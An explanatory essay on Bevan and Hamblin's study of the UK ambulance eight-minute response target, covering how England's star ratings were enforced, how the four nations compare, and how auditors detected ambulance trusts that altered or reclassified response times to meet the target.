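# Bevan and Hamblin's Ambulance Study as Evidence on Metric Gaming

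## The eight-minute target and how it was enforced, 1974–2002

Around the turn of the century, the four countries of the United Kingdom adopted the same target for their ambulance services, which was to reach 75% of possibly life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Their governments enforced it differently, and Bevan and Hamblin (2009), in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, asked whether the method of enforcement changed the result. They found that England, which publicly ranked its services and put managers' jobs at risk, was the only country to meet the target. They also found that staff at some English services had altered recorded times so that late responses counted as on time.

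Gwyn Bevan was an academic at the London School of Economics. Richard Hamblin worked at the Healthcare Commission, the inspectorate that had published the last of England's rankings, and had analysed the suspicious records himself. The study is therefore partly an insider's account, though an unflattering one.

### From the 1974 standards to the eight-minute target

The National Health Service (NHS) dates from 1948 and provides tax-funded health care, most of it free to the patient. Bevan and Hood (2006) point out in *What's Measured Is What Matters* that it has no directly elected layer below the health ministry in London and its counterparts in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, so pressure on a poor local service has to come largely from the centre. In England, public bodies called trusts run the hospitals and ambulances, and each ambulance trust covers one area. In the late 1990s,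 devolution transferred powers from London to new governments in the other three countries, which let each country set its own health policy. Their methods of measuring performance diverged from 1998.

Local authorities ran the ambulances in England and Wales until 1974, when the NHS took them over and found differences in standards that had no good rationale. National standards followed that year, based on an operational research study. In metropolitan areas, ambulances had to reach 50% of emergency calls within seven minutes and 95% within 14; elsewhere the limits were eight and 20 minutes. The standards changed little over the next two decades. By November 1996, according to Hansard (1996), the official record of Parliament, every English service had to reach half of its emergency calls within eight minutes, and 95% within 14 minutes in towns or 19 in rural areas.

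These standards treated all emergency calls alike, so a sprained ankle counted as much as a cardiac arrest. The National Audit Office's *The Scottish Ambulance Service* (1999) shows that Scottish crews answered calls first come, first served. An audit of 4,460 patients from one week in November 1997 confirmed that ambulances came no faster for patients who were more seriously ill. Patients with minor injuries or none may have accounted for a third of all emergency responses, and an ambulance reached them in nine minutes on average. Some very ill people waited longer as a result.

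An official review of English ambulance standards in 1996 proposed sorting calls by urgency. The government accepted the proposal in October, and four services planned to start in April 1997 with systems that other countries already used. Of the three resulting categories, the National Audit Office (2011) defines category A calls as immediately life-threatening, category B calls as serious but not immediately life-threatening, and category C calls as neither. Bevan and Hamblin describe category A calls as those that "may be immediately life threatening", which is closer to what a call handler can know over the telephone.

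The review had wanted services eventually to reach 90% of category A calls within eight minutes. Turner and Nicholl (2002) explain in *The Performance of Staffordshire Ambulance Service* that 75% began as an interim target, and English services had until the end of March 2001 to meet it. Trusts also had to reach 95% of all calls within 14 minutes in urban areas or 19 in rural ones. Staffordshire was the only English service to meet the 75% target in 1997–98, according to Hansard (1998).

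Ambulance services had differed over when to start timing a response. From April 1998, they had to start the clock once the call handler had the caller's telephone number, the exact location and the main complaint, according to a ministerial answer in Hansard (1998). The clock stopped when a response arrived at the scene. A paramedic on a motorbike or an approved first responder, such as a police officer or firefighter, could stop it.

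### Response time as a proxy for lives saved

The target used response time as a proxy, or measurable stand-in, for the goal of saving lives. It is hard to judge an ambulance service by deaths, because they also depend on the patient, bystanders and the hospital. Response times come from records that a service should keep anyway. Bevan and Hamblin thought a fast response to a life-threatening call looked like a good measure of what matters, and a much simpler one than any available for hospitals.

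The case for an eight-minute target was based on heart attacks. The Independent's *Ambulance service 'is slower than in 1995'* describes eight minutes as the longest a heart attack victim can wait for help to be useful, and reports an expert panel's advice that reaching 90% of the most urgent calls in that time could save 3,000 such patients a year. Ministers used a lower figure for the 75% target. Gisela Stuart, a health minister, told Parliament in February 2001 that it "could save 1,800 lives each year" among people under 75 suffering heart attacks (Hansard, 2001).

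Bevan and Hamblin trace the rationale to a Scottish study of cardiac arrest, in which the heart suddenly stops pumping. The target cannot have been based on this study, though the study can support it, because it appeared in June 2001, after the minister's statement and five years after the review. Pell, Sirel and colleagues (2001), in *Effect of reducing ambulance response times on deaths from out of hospital*, examined the arrests that the Scottish Ambulance Service attended between May 1991 and March 1998. They excluded responses slower than 15 minutes and arrests that happened in front of the crew, where a faster drive would have made little difference. Of the 10,554 remaining patients with complete records, 653 (6%) survived to leave hospital.

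The researchers built two statistical models on half of these patients and checked them on the other half. One model predicted who would receive a shock from a defibrillator, and the other predicted who would survive after a shock. Response time mattered in both, even after they adjusted for factors such as where the arrest happened and whether a bystander had attempted resuscitation. To estimate what faster crews might have achieved, the researchers shortened every response time in proportion until 90% fell within eight minutes, and then within five. Predicted survival rose to 8% with the eight-minute target and to 10% or 11% with the five-minute one, depending on whether one assumes that faster crews would also find more patients whom a shock could help.

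These numbers are limited evidence about the target's effect, because Pell and colleagues modelled a stricter 90% standard and their estimated gain came from speeding up every response. If nine in ten ambulances had been arriving within 12 minutes, for example, their method would cut a nine-minute response to six minutes and a six-minute response to four. But a service can meet the eight-minute target by bringing only the responses just over eight minutes under the limit.

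The Scottish results also fall far short of the official claim of 1,800 lives. Across all 13,822 arrests that met the study's criteria, a rise in survival from 6% to 8% would mean roughly 40 extra survivors a year in a population of 5.1 million. England has nearly ten times as many people, which suggests about 400 a year. This calculation is crude, and Pell and colleagues regarded their figures as minimum estimates because faster crews would also reach some people with chest pain before the heart stopped, and a third of patients who arrested after help had arrived survived. The official claim also covered heart attacks in general. Even so, the gap is too wide for the study to be cited as confirmation of the claim.

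Category A was wider still, covering calls with chest pain "or other potentially serious signs", according to Nicholl and Willoughby's 1998 letter to the *BMJ*, *Effects of ambulance response times are being evaluated*. Evidence about cardiac arrest gives little guidance on whether the ninth minute is any worse than the eighth for a patient who is breathing and has a pulse. Even for cardiac arrest, Pell and colleagues treated time as a continuous quantity, with each reduction helping a little. Under the target, however, a response of 7 minutes 59 seconds was a success and one of 8 minutes 1 second was a failure.

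Bevan and Hamblin also apply Goodhart's law to ambulances. The economist Charles Goodhart drew it from the British government's failure to control inflation through money supply targets in the 1980s: "Any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed on it ...". Here, the regularity is the link between response time and survival, which Pell and colleagues found in records from years when no public ranking depended on them. Once a ranking depends on the records, the people who produce them have a reason to behave differently, and a shorter recorded time may no longer mean a better chance of survival.

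Gaming usually means raising a measured score in ways that do not serve the goal behind it, or that harm that goal. Bevan and Hood call this "hitting the target and missing the point". They also count it as gaming when an organisation lets its work slip wherever no target applies.

### One target under four governments

Devolution created a natural experiment, a comparison of groups that circumstances rather than researchers have exposed to different treatments. Bevan and Hamblin describe how the four governments chose the same eight-minute target but set different deadlines for meeting it and responded differently to failure.

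| Country | Deadline for reaching 75% | Enforcement up to 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| England | March 2001 | Public ranking from 2002, with managers' jobs at risk |
| Wales | End of 2001 | Published results; lower interim targets after failure |
| Northern Ireland | 2005 | Little prominence; no government publication of results that Bevan and Hamblin could find |
| Scotland | 2007–08 | Little prominence; no government publication of results that Bevan and Hamblin could find |

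Bevan and Hood called the English regime "targets and terror". Its main instrument was the star rating, a score of zero to three stars published yearly for each NHS trust. The government first rated hospitals in 2001 and added ambulance trusts in 2002; the last ratings came out in 2005. A few "key targets", including the eight-minute target for ambulance trusts, largely determined the score. A longer list of indicators, the "balanced scorecard", counted for less.

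Under the 2004–05 rules, which for category A calls were much the same in earlier years, trusts received penalty points for missing targets. A trust that reached fewer than 65% of category A calls within eight minutes had "significantly underachieved" and received six points, enough for a rating of zero stars. A trust that reached between 65% and 74% had "underachieved" and received two points, and one that reached more than 74% received none. Two of these lesser failures on key targets, four points in all, left a trust with one star. This made the incentives uneven, because a trust shed four points by improving from 64% to 65% but none by improving from 65% to 74%, a far larger gain for patients.

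Other calls counted for less in the star ratings. A second key target covered the slowest category A responses, and a trust received six points if it reached fewer than 90% of category A calls within 14 or 19 minutes. Until the final year, the equivalent standard for categories B and C was part of the balanced scorecard, where its value depended on how other trusts performed, so managers could not know it in advance. No star-rating target rewarded reaching a category B or C call within eight minutes.

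When the first hospital ratings came out in 2001, the health secretary, Alan Milburn, called the 12 hospitals with zero stars the "dirty dozen", and six of their chief executives lost their jobs. Nurses at one zero-rated hospital asked for changing rooms because people were accosting them in the street when they wore their uniforms. Three stars brought public praise and "earned autonomy", meaning lighter supervision. An ambulance trust that missed its response targets also had to draw up a recovery plan with its regional health authority, according to Hansard (2002). The ratings were not wholly mechanical. HSJ (2004), a magazine for health service managers, reported that one ambulance trust had moved up to three stars in 2002 after Milburn queried its ranking.

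Bevan and Hamblin took their theory of why such a system should work from the American researcher Judith Hibbard. She and her colleagues had run an experiment with a report on the quality of 24 hospitals in Wisconsin. They publicised some hospitals' results widely, sent other hospitals their results in private, and gave the rest no report. The hospitals in the public group made significantly greater efforts to improve than those in the other two. Patients did not leave the poor performers, so managers were protecting their reputations rather than their market share. Hibbard concluded that a measurement system needs to rank providers, reach the public, be easy to understand and be repeated so that people can see who has improved. Star ratings met all four conditions. However, chief executives also risked dismissal under star ratings, and Bevan and Hamblin concede that further research would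 have to separate the effects of shame and of that threat.

The other three governments relied on ambulance services to notice their own shortfalls and act on them. In Wales, the five services merged into a single trust in 1998, and in 1999 the trust received the same 75% target as England, with the same deadline. Its results were published yearly from 1999 and quarterly for each region from 2001, so publication alone cannot be what made England different.

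After the Welsh trust missed the target, the government set an easier one. According to Bevan and Hamblin, the share required within eight minutes fell to 65% in April 2004 and to 60% a year later, when the government added targets of 70% within nine minutes and 75% within ten. The Wales Audit Office's *Ambulance Services in Wales* (2006) dates the first of these "milestones" to April 2003 and describes them as steps towards a 75% standard that remained in force. On either account, the Welsh trust could have met its 60% milestone with a performance that would have earned an English trust zero stars. Wales also had only one ambulance trust to rank, whereas England had about 30.

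Scotland started further behind. In December 1999 the National Audit Office found that the Scottish authorities had not yet decided whether to prioritise calls, so there was no category A to measure. The service was also missing its older standard in some places, including Glasgow, where about one ambulance in three arrived within seven minutes against a target of one in two. Scotland eventually set a deadline for the eight-minute target that fell after England had abolished star ratings. Bevan and Hamblin criticised the delay, asking why it made sense to wait years longer elsewhere if the target was a way of saving lives in England and Wales by 2001. The delay also makes Scotland a weaker comparison, because its ambulance service was not due to meet the target while star ratings were in use. Northern Ireland's deadline came only in the final year of the ratings, so Wales is the closest match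 to England.

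## What happened to reported response times, 2000–2012

In 2000–01, the last financial year before star ratings covered ambulances, three of England's 32 ambulance trusts met the eight-minute target. The best trust reached 87% of its category A calls within eight minutes and the worst, London, reached 42%. By 2004–05, according to Bevan and Hamblin, 26 of 31 trusts met the target and results ranged from 68% to 88%. The best result hardly changed, so most of the change came from weak trusts catching up. At least 17 trusts had started below 65%, the level that would later mean zero stars, and by 2004–05 none was below it.

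The largest rise came in 2001–02, when the number of trusts meeting the target went from three to 13. Bevan and Hamblin count this as the first year under star ratings because the 2002 ratings covered it. But no ambulance trust had yet received a rating, so managers who responded to the ratings that year did so in anticipation. The deadline for the target had also just passed, which may explain part of the rise. The later increases, to 17, 22 and then 26 trusts, are easier to attribute to the ratings.

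Altered records account for some of the improvement, but services also changed how they worked. Reaching more calls within eight minutes requires enough crews on duty at the busiest times. In Essex, new managers improved staffing, bought vehicles and equipment, and developed the role of emergency care practitioner, who can treat some patients at the scene. London followed a service improvement plan, and its eight-minute response rate rose from 40% to 75.1%.

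Results elsewhere stayed far below the target, as figures from the Wales Audit Office show:

| Category A calls reached within eight minutes | 2003–04 | 2004–05 | 2005–06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| England | 75.7% | 76.2% | 74% |
| Scotland (mainland only) | 56.5% | 57% | 58.5% |
| Wales | 52% | 57.7% | 57% |

The last English figure is adjusted for inaccurate recording at six trusts. Bevan and Hamblin could find only one result for Northern Ireland, 51% in 2005–06, which a minister had given in the House of Lords. The services in all three other countries would have received zero stars under the English rules.

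Wales missed successive targets of 75%, 65% and 60%. Between April 2004 and the audit in late 2006, its ambulance trust reached 60% in only two separate months. Many responses missed the cut-off by more than a few seconds. Monthly results against the trust's additional target, 70% within nine minutes, ranged from 59% to 66%, and one category A patient in 20 waited more than 22 and a half minutes.

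### The comparison inside England

Bevan and Hamblin also compared the same English trusts' performance on four measures that had different weights in the star ratings. The table gives the number of trusts that met each standard.

| Standard | Place in the ratings | 2000–01 | 2001–02 | 2002–03 | 2003–04 | 2004–05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% of category A calls within 8 minutes | Key target | 3 | 13 | 17 | 22 | 26 |
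| 95% of category A calls within 14 or 19 minutes | Key target | 19 | 24 | 22 | 21 | 25 |
| 95% of category B and C calls within 14 or 19 minutes | Balanced scorecard until 2004 | 13 | 18 | 13 | 11 | 7 |
| 75% of category B and C calls within 8 minutes | None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Only one trust in any year reached 75% of its category B and C calls within eight minutes, and the worst result fell from 35% to 27%. Trusts had plenty of room to improve on this measure but were not rewarded for it. On the slower standard for the same calls, which counted slightly toward the ratings, results improved at first and then slipped. The final-year figure of seven trusts covers April to September 2004, when this standard no longer counted toward the ratings. For the next six months, the inspectorate made the 14- or 19-minute standard a key target for category B calls alone, and ten trusts met it.

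This comparison provides evidence about incentives without relying on another country. The same managers ran both kinds of response, with the same crews, vehicles, roads and budget. England's improvement was concentrated in the calls that determined a trust's rating, whereas extra money or easier geography would probably have made ambulances faster for most callers.

However, sorting calls by urgency is supposed to improve category A times relative to the rest, even without star ratings. A service that sends its nearest ambulance to a suspected cardiac arrest and makes a patient with a sprained ankle wait is doing what the 1996 review asked for. Demand was also rising, so a trust that kept its category B and C times steady may have been working harder to do so. The two comparisons are therefore stronger evidence together than separately, because Wales also sorted its calls but its category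 A results remained poor.

The comparison inside England also uses recorded times. A trust that wanted a better rating had as much reason to improve its records of category A calls as to send ambulances to them faster. Either response would produce the pattern in the table.

### Reputation as the explanation

Bevan and Hamblin considered three ways in which measuring a service might improve it. Managers might act simply because they could see from the figures where they were failing. Patients might use the figures to choose a better provider. Or managers might fear for their organisation's reputation. The Welsh and Scottish governments relied on the first. The second hardly applies to ambulances, because patients don't compare providers in an emergency.

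Judith Hibbard's Wisconsin experiment points to the third, reputation, since hospitals tried harder when their results were public even though patients did not leave the poor performers. No minister could dismiss a Wisconsin hospital manager, so reputation can evidently motivate managers without the threat to their jobs that existed in England. But the finding that Bevan and Hamblin rely on is about efforts to improve, which might not make patients healthier.

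Bevan and Hamblin found the same pattern in two older schemes that published hospital death rates. In 1989, New York State began publishing death rates after heart bypass surgery, adjusted for how ill the patients were, and identified hospitals with unusually poor results. By 1992, it had the lowest adjusted death rate of any American state. In an account of four New York hospitals, those named as poor performers had used the data to improve, while the others had largely ignored it. Scotland's reports on hospital outcomes were designed to avoid a league table, and hospital staff rarely used them. However, New York did not rank its hospitals, so its scheme met only three of Hibbard's four conditions. The scheme may also have given surgeons a reason to refuse the sickest patients.

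Hospital waiting times allow a closer parallel test, which Propper, Sutton and colleagues carried out in *Did 'targets and terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (2007). From 2000, England set a maximum wait for planned hospital treatment, cut it in stages from 18 months towards six, and enforced it through the star ratings. Scotland kept a 12-month guarantee with no comparable penalties. The researchers used a method called difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change in the group that a policy affected:

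(England after − England before) − (Scotland after − Scotland before)

Comparing the change in England with the change in Scotland removes any fixed difference between the countries and any trend they share. The researchers compared 1997–99 with 2000–04 and left out the year of devolution. The share of waiting patients who had waited more than six months fell by between six and nine percentage points more in England than in Scotland. For waits of more than a year, the fall was about 60% of the original share.

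The range arises because Scotland's published figures left out patients who had turned down an appointment, were temporarily unfit for treatment or had a low clinical priority. In December 2002, these patients made up 28% of everyone waiting. In the published figures, Scotland had a smaller share of long waits than England throughout. When the researchers added the missing patients back, Scotland had the larger share from March 2000. The estimated effect of the English policy was negative and statistically significant with or without these patients. It generally shrank when the researchers controlled for spending, staffing or the health of the population, but it did not disappear.

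Propper, Sutton and colleagues then looked for hidden harms in *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (2008). They estimated that the policy had cut the average wait by 13 days and the 90th-percentile wait by 55 days. English hospitals treated more planned patients without admitting fewer emergencies, and the researchers found no rise in death rates to suggest worse care. Some hospitals did improve their figures by taking patients off the waiting list, temporarily or permanently. The same regime therefore changed results in hospitals too, where neglect of untargeted work is harder to find than in the ambulance figures for category B and C calls.

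### Other explanations for the gap

England's 31 trusts all came under star ratings at once, so they count as a single case in a comparison between countries. Any other difference between England and its neighbours in those years could in principle explain the result. In 2013, the Department of Health in London told researchers who wanted to evaluate its latest reforms that comparing England with the other countries would not convince it, because too many other things differed.

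Bevan, Karanikolos and colleagues (2014), in *The four health systems of the United Kingdom*, thought this objection was a convenient way for health departments to avoid embarrassment. All four systems are tax-funded, universal and largely free to the patient, which makes them unusually comparable by international standards. The researchers accepted that England as a whole is a poor match for much smaller countries, so they added figures for North East England. The region is similar to Wales in population (2.6 million compared with 3 million), illness and economic activity. Its ambulances reached more than 75% of category A calls within eight minutes in every year from 2004–05 to 2011–12, slightly better than the English average. Size and poverty are therefore unlikely to explain the Welsh results.

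Geography is a more serious possibility, because Wales is more thinly populated than the North East, but rural English services also did better than Wales. The Wales Audit Office compared Wales with 23 of them, which reached between 69% and 88% of category A calls in time in 2005–06, against 57% in Wales. Three of the 23 had recorded some times incorrectly, but this is unlikely to explain why all of them did better. Ambulances in Powys, which is over a hundred miles long and has no district general hospital, reached 43% of these calls in time that year, but the worst Welsh results were not confined to remote areas. In Bridgend, ambulances reached no more than half in time in any quarter, while in rural Conwy they reached at least 72%.

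The Welsh trust blamed a lack of money to meet rising demand. Its emergency incidents had risen by 43% in five years, but this was in the middle of the range for rural English services. Its income had risen by 73% over the same period, and the auditors found that its funding and staffing were relatively high for a UK ambulance service.

They blamed management. Some staff rotas were eight years old, and the trust had more crews than it needed overall but too few at busy times. It had bought 46 ambulances that were not fully fit for purpose, and two interim chief executives had resigned. If Wales had worse managers than England, the star ratings may have mattered less than they seem to. But the English system was supposed to work by replacing or frightening poor managers, and London had recovered from similar trouble, so weaker incentives could also explain why poor management persisted in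 Wales. The evidence is not enough to determine how Welsh managers would have behaved under English rules.

The countries might also have defined category A calls differently. From April 2005, Wales placed every call about a child under two in this category, whatever the symptoms. To test whether this mattered, the auditors reclassified 471,000 Welsh emergency calls by the English rules. The number in category A rose by only 0.6%, from 180,363 to 181,482, and they concluded that the comparison was valid. Bevan and colleagues later relied on this check to treat all four countries' figures as comparable, although it covered only England and Wales. It also tested the written rules, not how call handlers applied them. Even within England, where trusts had the same rules, the share of emergency calls they placed in category A varied fivefold.

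Wales also adopted call prioritisation later, in September 2003 according to the Wales Audit Office, when most English trusts had been using it for at least two years. The Welsh result rose by almost six percentage points in 2004–05, which may reflect the new system, but then stalled at 57%.

These checks make it hard to explain the gap between England and Wales without the difference in enforcement, but they are much less useful for showing which part of the enforcement mattered. English trusts faced public ranking, threats to managers' jobs and close scrutiny all at once. Propper and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot separate these elements for hospitals, and the ambulance study has far less data. Evidence from Wisconsin and New York suggests that publicity can work without dismissals, but it does not show how much publicity contributed in England.

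### The catch-up after 2006

Star ratings ended in 2005, and over the next few years Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland closed most of the gap with England. According to Bevan and colleagues, ambulances there reached about 56% of category A calls within eight minutes in 2006–07. By 2011–12, the figure was 73% in Scotland and Northern Ireland and 68% in Wales, while England stayed at around 75%. In April 2008, England began starting the clock as soon as a call reached the control room, so its crews had to respond faster to achieve the same result. Because the countries started the clock at different points, the remaining gap may understate England's lead.

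The London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine's *NHS performance gap narrows across the UK* (2014) links Scotland's improvement to tougher sanctions and targets from 2005, which would make it a second success for the English method. But the approaching deadline for Scotland's 75% target fits the timing at least as well as the sanctions do, because the ambulance figures had still not improved in 2006–07 and the target fell due on the mainland in the final quarter of 2007–08. Bevan and colleagues trace the change of policy to unfavourable comparisons with the rest of the UK. If so, embarrassment may have worked on the Scottish government as it had on English managers.

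In Wales, the pressure came from what was effectively a public inquiry. The National Assembly voted unanimously for it in July 2006, after a former interim chief executive claimed that the ambulance service was losing 500 lives a year that could have been saved. The auditors held eight public hearings and published a damning report that December. By then, the trust had a new chief executive and a draft modernisation plan, and in April 2008 the government raised its target from 60% back to 65%. The inquiry damaged the service's reputation without ranking it, but the service also got new managers, so it is hard to separate the effect of the damaged reputation from that of the new management, as it is in England. The improvement was also fragile. Bevan and colleagues note that the Welsh service had since missed even the 65% target for 13 months in a row.

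Northern Ireland is the hardest case for Bevan and Hamblin's explanation. Its result rose from 50% in 2004–05 to 73% in 2011–12, the largest gain of the three. Bevan and colleagues record one change, a target that rose each year from 65% in 2007–08 to 70% and then 72.5%. Jennifer Dixon and Andrew McKeon, who wrote the foreword to their report, say Northern Ireland's health service lacked strong performance management. Managers there may have faced pressure that these sources don't mention, but nothing in the sources resembles star ratings.

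The catch-up therefore weakens the claim that measurement must threaten reputations to work. Northern Ireland appears to have improved about as much as England with rising targets alone, and England kept its gain after the star ratings ended. The evidence still supports a more modest claim, that services respond when a government sets a demanding target and pursues it. Wales improved little while its government was lowering the target, and all three countries improved once their governments demanded more. Nicholas Mays, who led the 2014 research, thought it clear that "targets and effective performance management can produce results", but only in a small number of areas. Star ratings may have mattered most for the speed of improvement, since England reached 75% years before any of its neighbours came close.

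## How altered response times were found and measured, 2002–2011

Staffordshire had the best result in England in 2000–01, reaching 87% of category A calls within eight minutes. The Department of Health asked researchers at the University of Sheffield how the trust had managed it, what other trusts could copy and whether the figures were accurate. In June 2002, Turner and Nicholl reported that a significant part of the improvement was real, but that some recorded times were too short to be true.

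### The Staffordshire records

Turner and Nicholl plotted the share of responses that took one minute, two minutes and so on, using records from the spring of 1995, 1997, 1998 and 1999. In Staffordshire, the share dropped suddenly at nine minutes in 1997, and at eight minutes after new standards made clear that eight was the target. They had not seen such a drop in other ambulance services.

They looked for an innocent explanation. If the trust had stationed its ambulances so that patients were either well within reach or far out of it, the distances to patients would also have shown a break, but there was none. Crews might have driven faster when they were about to run late, but it is hard to see why they would not have driven that fast every time. The total time from call to hospital had no sudden drop either. Between 1995 and 1997, the median response time fell from nine minutes to seven,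 but the median time at the scene rose from 11 minutes to 15. Some of the time cut from responses had apparently just been recorded as time at the scene instead.

Part of the explanation was selective editing. Crews sometimes forgot to report their arrival, which made a response look slower than it was. Control room staff reviewed times just over eight minutes and shortened some of them when they found that the crew had already been at the scene. They had no reason to review a time of seven minutes that should have been six. Even if every correction were accurate, the graph would still drop at eight minutes, so a drop alone does not prove that anyone falsified a record.

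The researchers therefore checked speeds as well. For 271 emergency calls from 1999, they compared the recorded response time with the straight-line distance to the patient and fitted this line:

response time in minutes = 3.7 + 0.7 × distance in kilometres

In Staffordshire, each extra kilometre added only 0.7 minutes to response times, which implies that ambulances averaged more than 70 miles an hour on real roads. In another service, each kilometre added 1.2 minutes, or about 45 miles an hour. The Staffordshire speed was still above 60 miles an hour after the researchers left out first responders, who had exceeded eight minutes in only two of 29 recorded responses. Turner and Nicholl concluded that some recorded times were too short, but that the trust was reaching at least 75% of calls within eight minutes.

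These records date from more than two years before ambulance trusts received star ratings. The ratings may have encouraged staff to shorten recorded times, but they did not start the practice in Staffordshire.

### The CHI investigation

The Staffordshire service was among the witnesses who testified to the House of Commons Public Administration Committee in November 2002. According to Bevan and Hamblin, the committee heard evidence that year about problems in how trusts classified calls and recorded times. The Independent noted that the committee's 2003 report cited evidence of "near-corrupt" practices at some ambulance trusts.

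The Commission for Health Improvement (CHI), then the NHS inspectorate, was reviewing ambulance trusts one by one when it discovered that staff at one trust had changed response times of more than eight minutes to less than eight, a practice that official reports call "correction". A reanalysis of records from all the English services then found altered response times at around a third of trusts.

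CHI published its overall findings in September 2003. Public Finance's *Ambulance trusts fudge response data* (2003) reports that the alterations had raised recorded performance by 2% to 6%. CHI blamed loose guidelines, poor understanding of the software, over-simple targets and fear of failure. Jocelyn Cornwell, its acting chief executive, said that staff usually felt under pressure "to give the right answer", or took pride in their trust to the point of "misplaced zeal".

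Some press reports gave a higher figure. Firehouse's *Ambulance Trusts Give Bogus 999 Figures* (2003) attributed to CHI a finding that half of all English ambulance trusts had submitted false figures. It appeared in March, six months before CHI's overall report, which, according to Hansard (2003), brought together the reviews of individual trusts. The March figure may have come from an incomplete set of reviews or included trusts whose records were merely careless. CHI's own figure of a third is better supported, and it fits a later count in Public Finance's *Trusts misreported response times* (2006), which mentions that CHI had faulted at least nine of the 31 trusts.

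The government accepted that trusts sometimes recorded times inconsistently. In a written answer in Hansard (2003), the health minister Rosie Winterton promised "serious consequences" for anyone who manipulated the data and said the department would explore adding measures of clinical outcomes. She saw no immediate prospect of dropping the eight-minute standard.

### How the frequency test worked

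Response times depend on distance, traffic and luck, none of which changes abruptly at eight minutes. A graph of category A calls by response time should therefore decline past its peak with some noise but no jump at eight minutes. Bevan and Hamblin show one trust's graph with this shape. In the graphs from several other trusts, the number of calls falls sharply just after eight minutes, and one has a large spike at eight minutes.

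Where a trust had a clear break at exactly eight minutes, CHI fitted a regression line to the number of calls at each response time from 7:01 to 8:00, giving more weight to times with more calls. It used the line to predict how many calls should have taken between 8:01 and 9:00, and compared the prediction with the recorded number. If staff had changed the times of late calls to bring them within the limit, the ninth minute would contain fewer calls than predicted.

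In most of the cases that CHI judged significant, the recorded number fell outside the 95% prediction interval, the range that should contain it 95% of the time if the earlier pattern had continued. Because this was not true of every case, CHI must have relied partly on other evidence or judgement.

One trust's recorded response times had a spike at every whole minute. Changing 5:20 to 5:00 or 11:10 to 11:00 would not help a trust meet the target, so these spikes suggest rounding. Bevan and Hamblin explain that staff at this trust had entered many of the response times by hand, to the nearest minute. Rounding can still improve a trust's results, because a response of 8:20 becomes 8:00 and counts as on time, while one of 7:40 also becomes 8:00 but was already on time.

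CHI fitted the line to calls recorded between 7:01 and 8:00, which weakens the test. Staff who alter a late time are likely to enter one in that minute, so the line is partly fitted to false times when it should represent only accurate ones. If staff spread the altered times evenly across that minute, each one adds a call to the prediction for the next minute, and the shortfall looks twice as large as it is.

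Uneven alterations also change the line's slope. With an unweighted line through the counts for each second, a record moved to exactly 8:00 raises the prediction by about seven calls, while one moved to 7:01 lowers it by about five. The bias can therefore go either way, but a spike at eight minutes would make the test overstate the alteration. Fitting the line to times further from the limit, on both sides, would avoid most of this problem.

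### An invented example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a trust receives 1,000 category A calls and reaches 700 of them in time. Honest records would have about 80 calls in the ninth minute, but the trust's records have 30. Staff have probably moved the other 50 under the limit, so the trust reports reaching 75% of calls in time when the true figure is 70%.

This assumes the prediction of 80 is right. If staff spread the 50 altered times evenly between 7:01 and 8:00, CHI's method would predict about 130. The apparent shortfall would be 100 calls, and an inspector would estimate the true result at 65%.

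The trust could also report 75% without changing a single time. If staff reclassify 67 of the 300 late calls as category B, 933 category A calls remain, and 700 out of 933 is just over 75%. Whether the frequency test detects this depends on which calls they choose:

- If they choose calls that took more than nine minutes, the ninth minute still contains 80 calls and the test finds nothing.
- If they choose late calls at random, about 18 come from the ninth minute, leaving 62. In 1,000 calls this could easily be chance, but the same proportions in a much larger set of records would produce a visible step at eight minutes.
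- If they take all 67 from the ninth minute, the test finds a large gap, which an inspector might mistake for altered times.

An inspector could tell altered times from reclassified calls by checking for a cluster of response times just below eight minutes. Altering times creates this cluster, while reclassifying calls only leaves a gap above eight minutes.

### The 2006 and 2007 findings

Trusts continued to misreport response times after CHI's report. In 2006, whistle-blowers at one trust contacted the NHS counter-fraud service, and a Department of Health audit then found that six of England's 31 trusts had done so. Public Finance names all six. In Cumbria, South Yorkshire, West Yorkshire and the West Midlands, either someone had deliberately set the system to start the clock only after a detailed diagnosis, or the trust had failed to synchronise its clocks. Staffordshire, the West Country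 and the West Midlands had mismanaged their data, mainly by recategorising calls afterwards to suit the response time. CHI had already found that at least three of the six, South Yorkshire, West Yorkshire and the West Midlands, had deliberately changed response times.

The effect may have been small in some places. Michael Fabricant, a local MP defending the Staffordshire ambulance service, put the service's error at less than 0.5% in *WHITEHALL ATTACK ON STAFFS AMBULANCE*. The department nevertheless required trusts to seek approval before changing the computer systems that recorded response times, and arranged for software suppliers to prevent trusts from making such changes themselves.

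Six is probably an undercount of the trusts with unreliable records, because it leaves out Wiltshire. In 2007 the Audit Commission, a public spending watchdog, reported that control room staff there had manually changed the times of nearly 600 category A calls, more than one a day, and nearly 90 category B calls between April 2005 and July 2006. Bevan and Hamblin add that CHI had identified Wiltshire as one of the worst offenders, and that the trust had changed its leadership at least twice since.

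The alterations outlasted the star ratings. The last ratings covered 2004–05, so Wiltshire's staff were changing records that would never count towards one. Managers were still under pressure to meet the eight-minute target, however, and the Audit Commission blamed a culture in which "managers' jobs depend on achieving specific targets".

### Other ways to meet the target

Altering response times was only one way to improve the score without improving care. The evidence for the other practices varies, and CHI's frequency test would not detect most of them.

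| Practice | Strongest evidence | Would the frequency test detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Altering late times | Strong: CHI's investigation and the Wiltshire audit | Usually, if many of the true times were just over eight minutes |
| Reclassifying late calls | Moderate: one case proved by CHI, and three trusts in the 2006 audit | Only if staff removed enough calls just over eight minutes |
| Starting the clock late | Strong that it happened, weaker on intent: the 2006 audit | No, because it shortens every recorded time |
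| Moving ambulances towards towns | Weak: allegations to CHI | No, because the recorded times are true |
| Sending several vehicles to one call | Strong that it happened: national dispatch figures | No, because the recorded times are true |

Staff at many trusts alleged that control rooms put a call in category A if they expected to reach it within eight minutes and in a lower category if they did not. Others described changing the category after the call was over. CHI found hard evidence only once, and the trust involved stopped doing it. The fivefold variation in how many calls trusts placed in category A suggests they had ample opportunity to do this, but does not prove that they did. Different software can also sort calls differently. According to the National Audit Office's *Transforming NHS ambulance services* (2011), the system used in North East England placed 24.6% of calls in category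 A, compared with 28.8% elsewhere.

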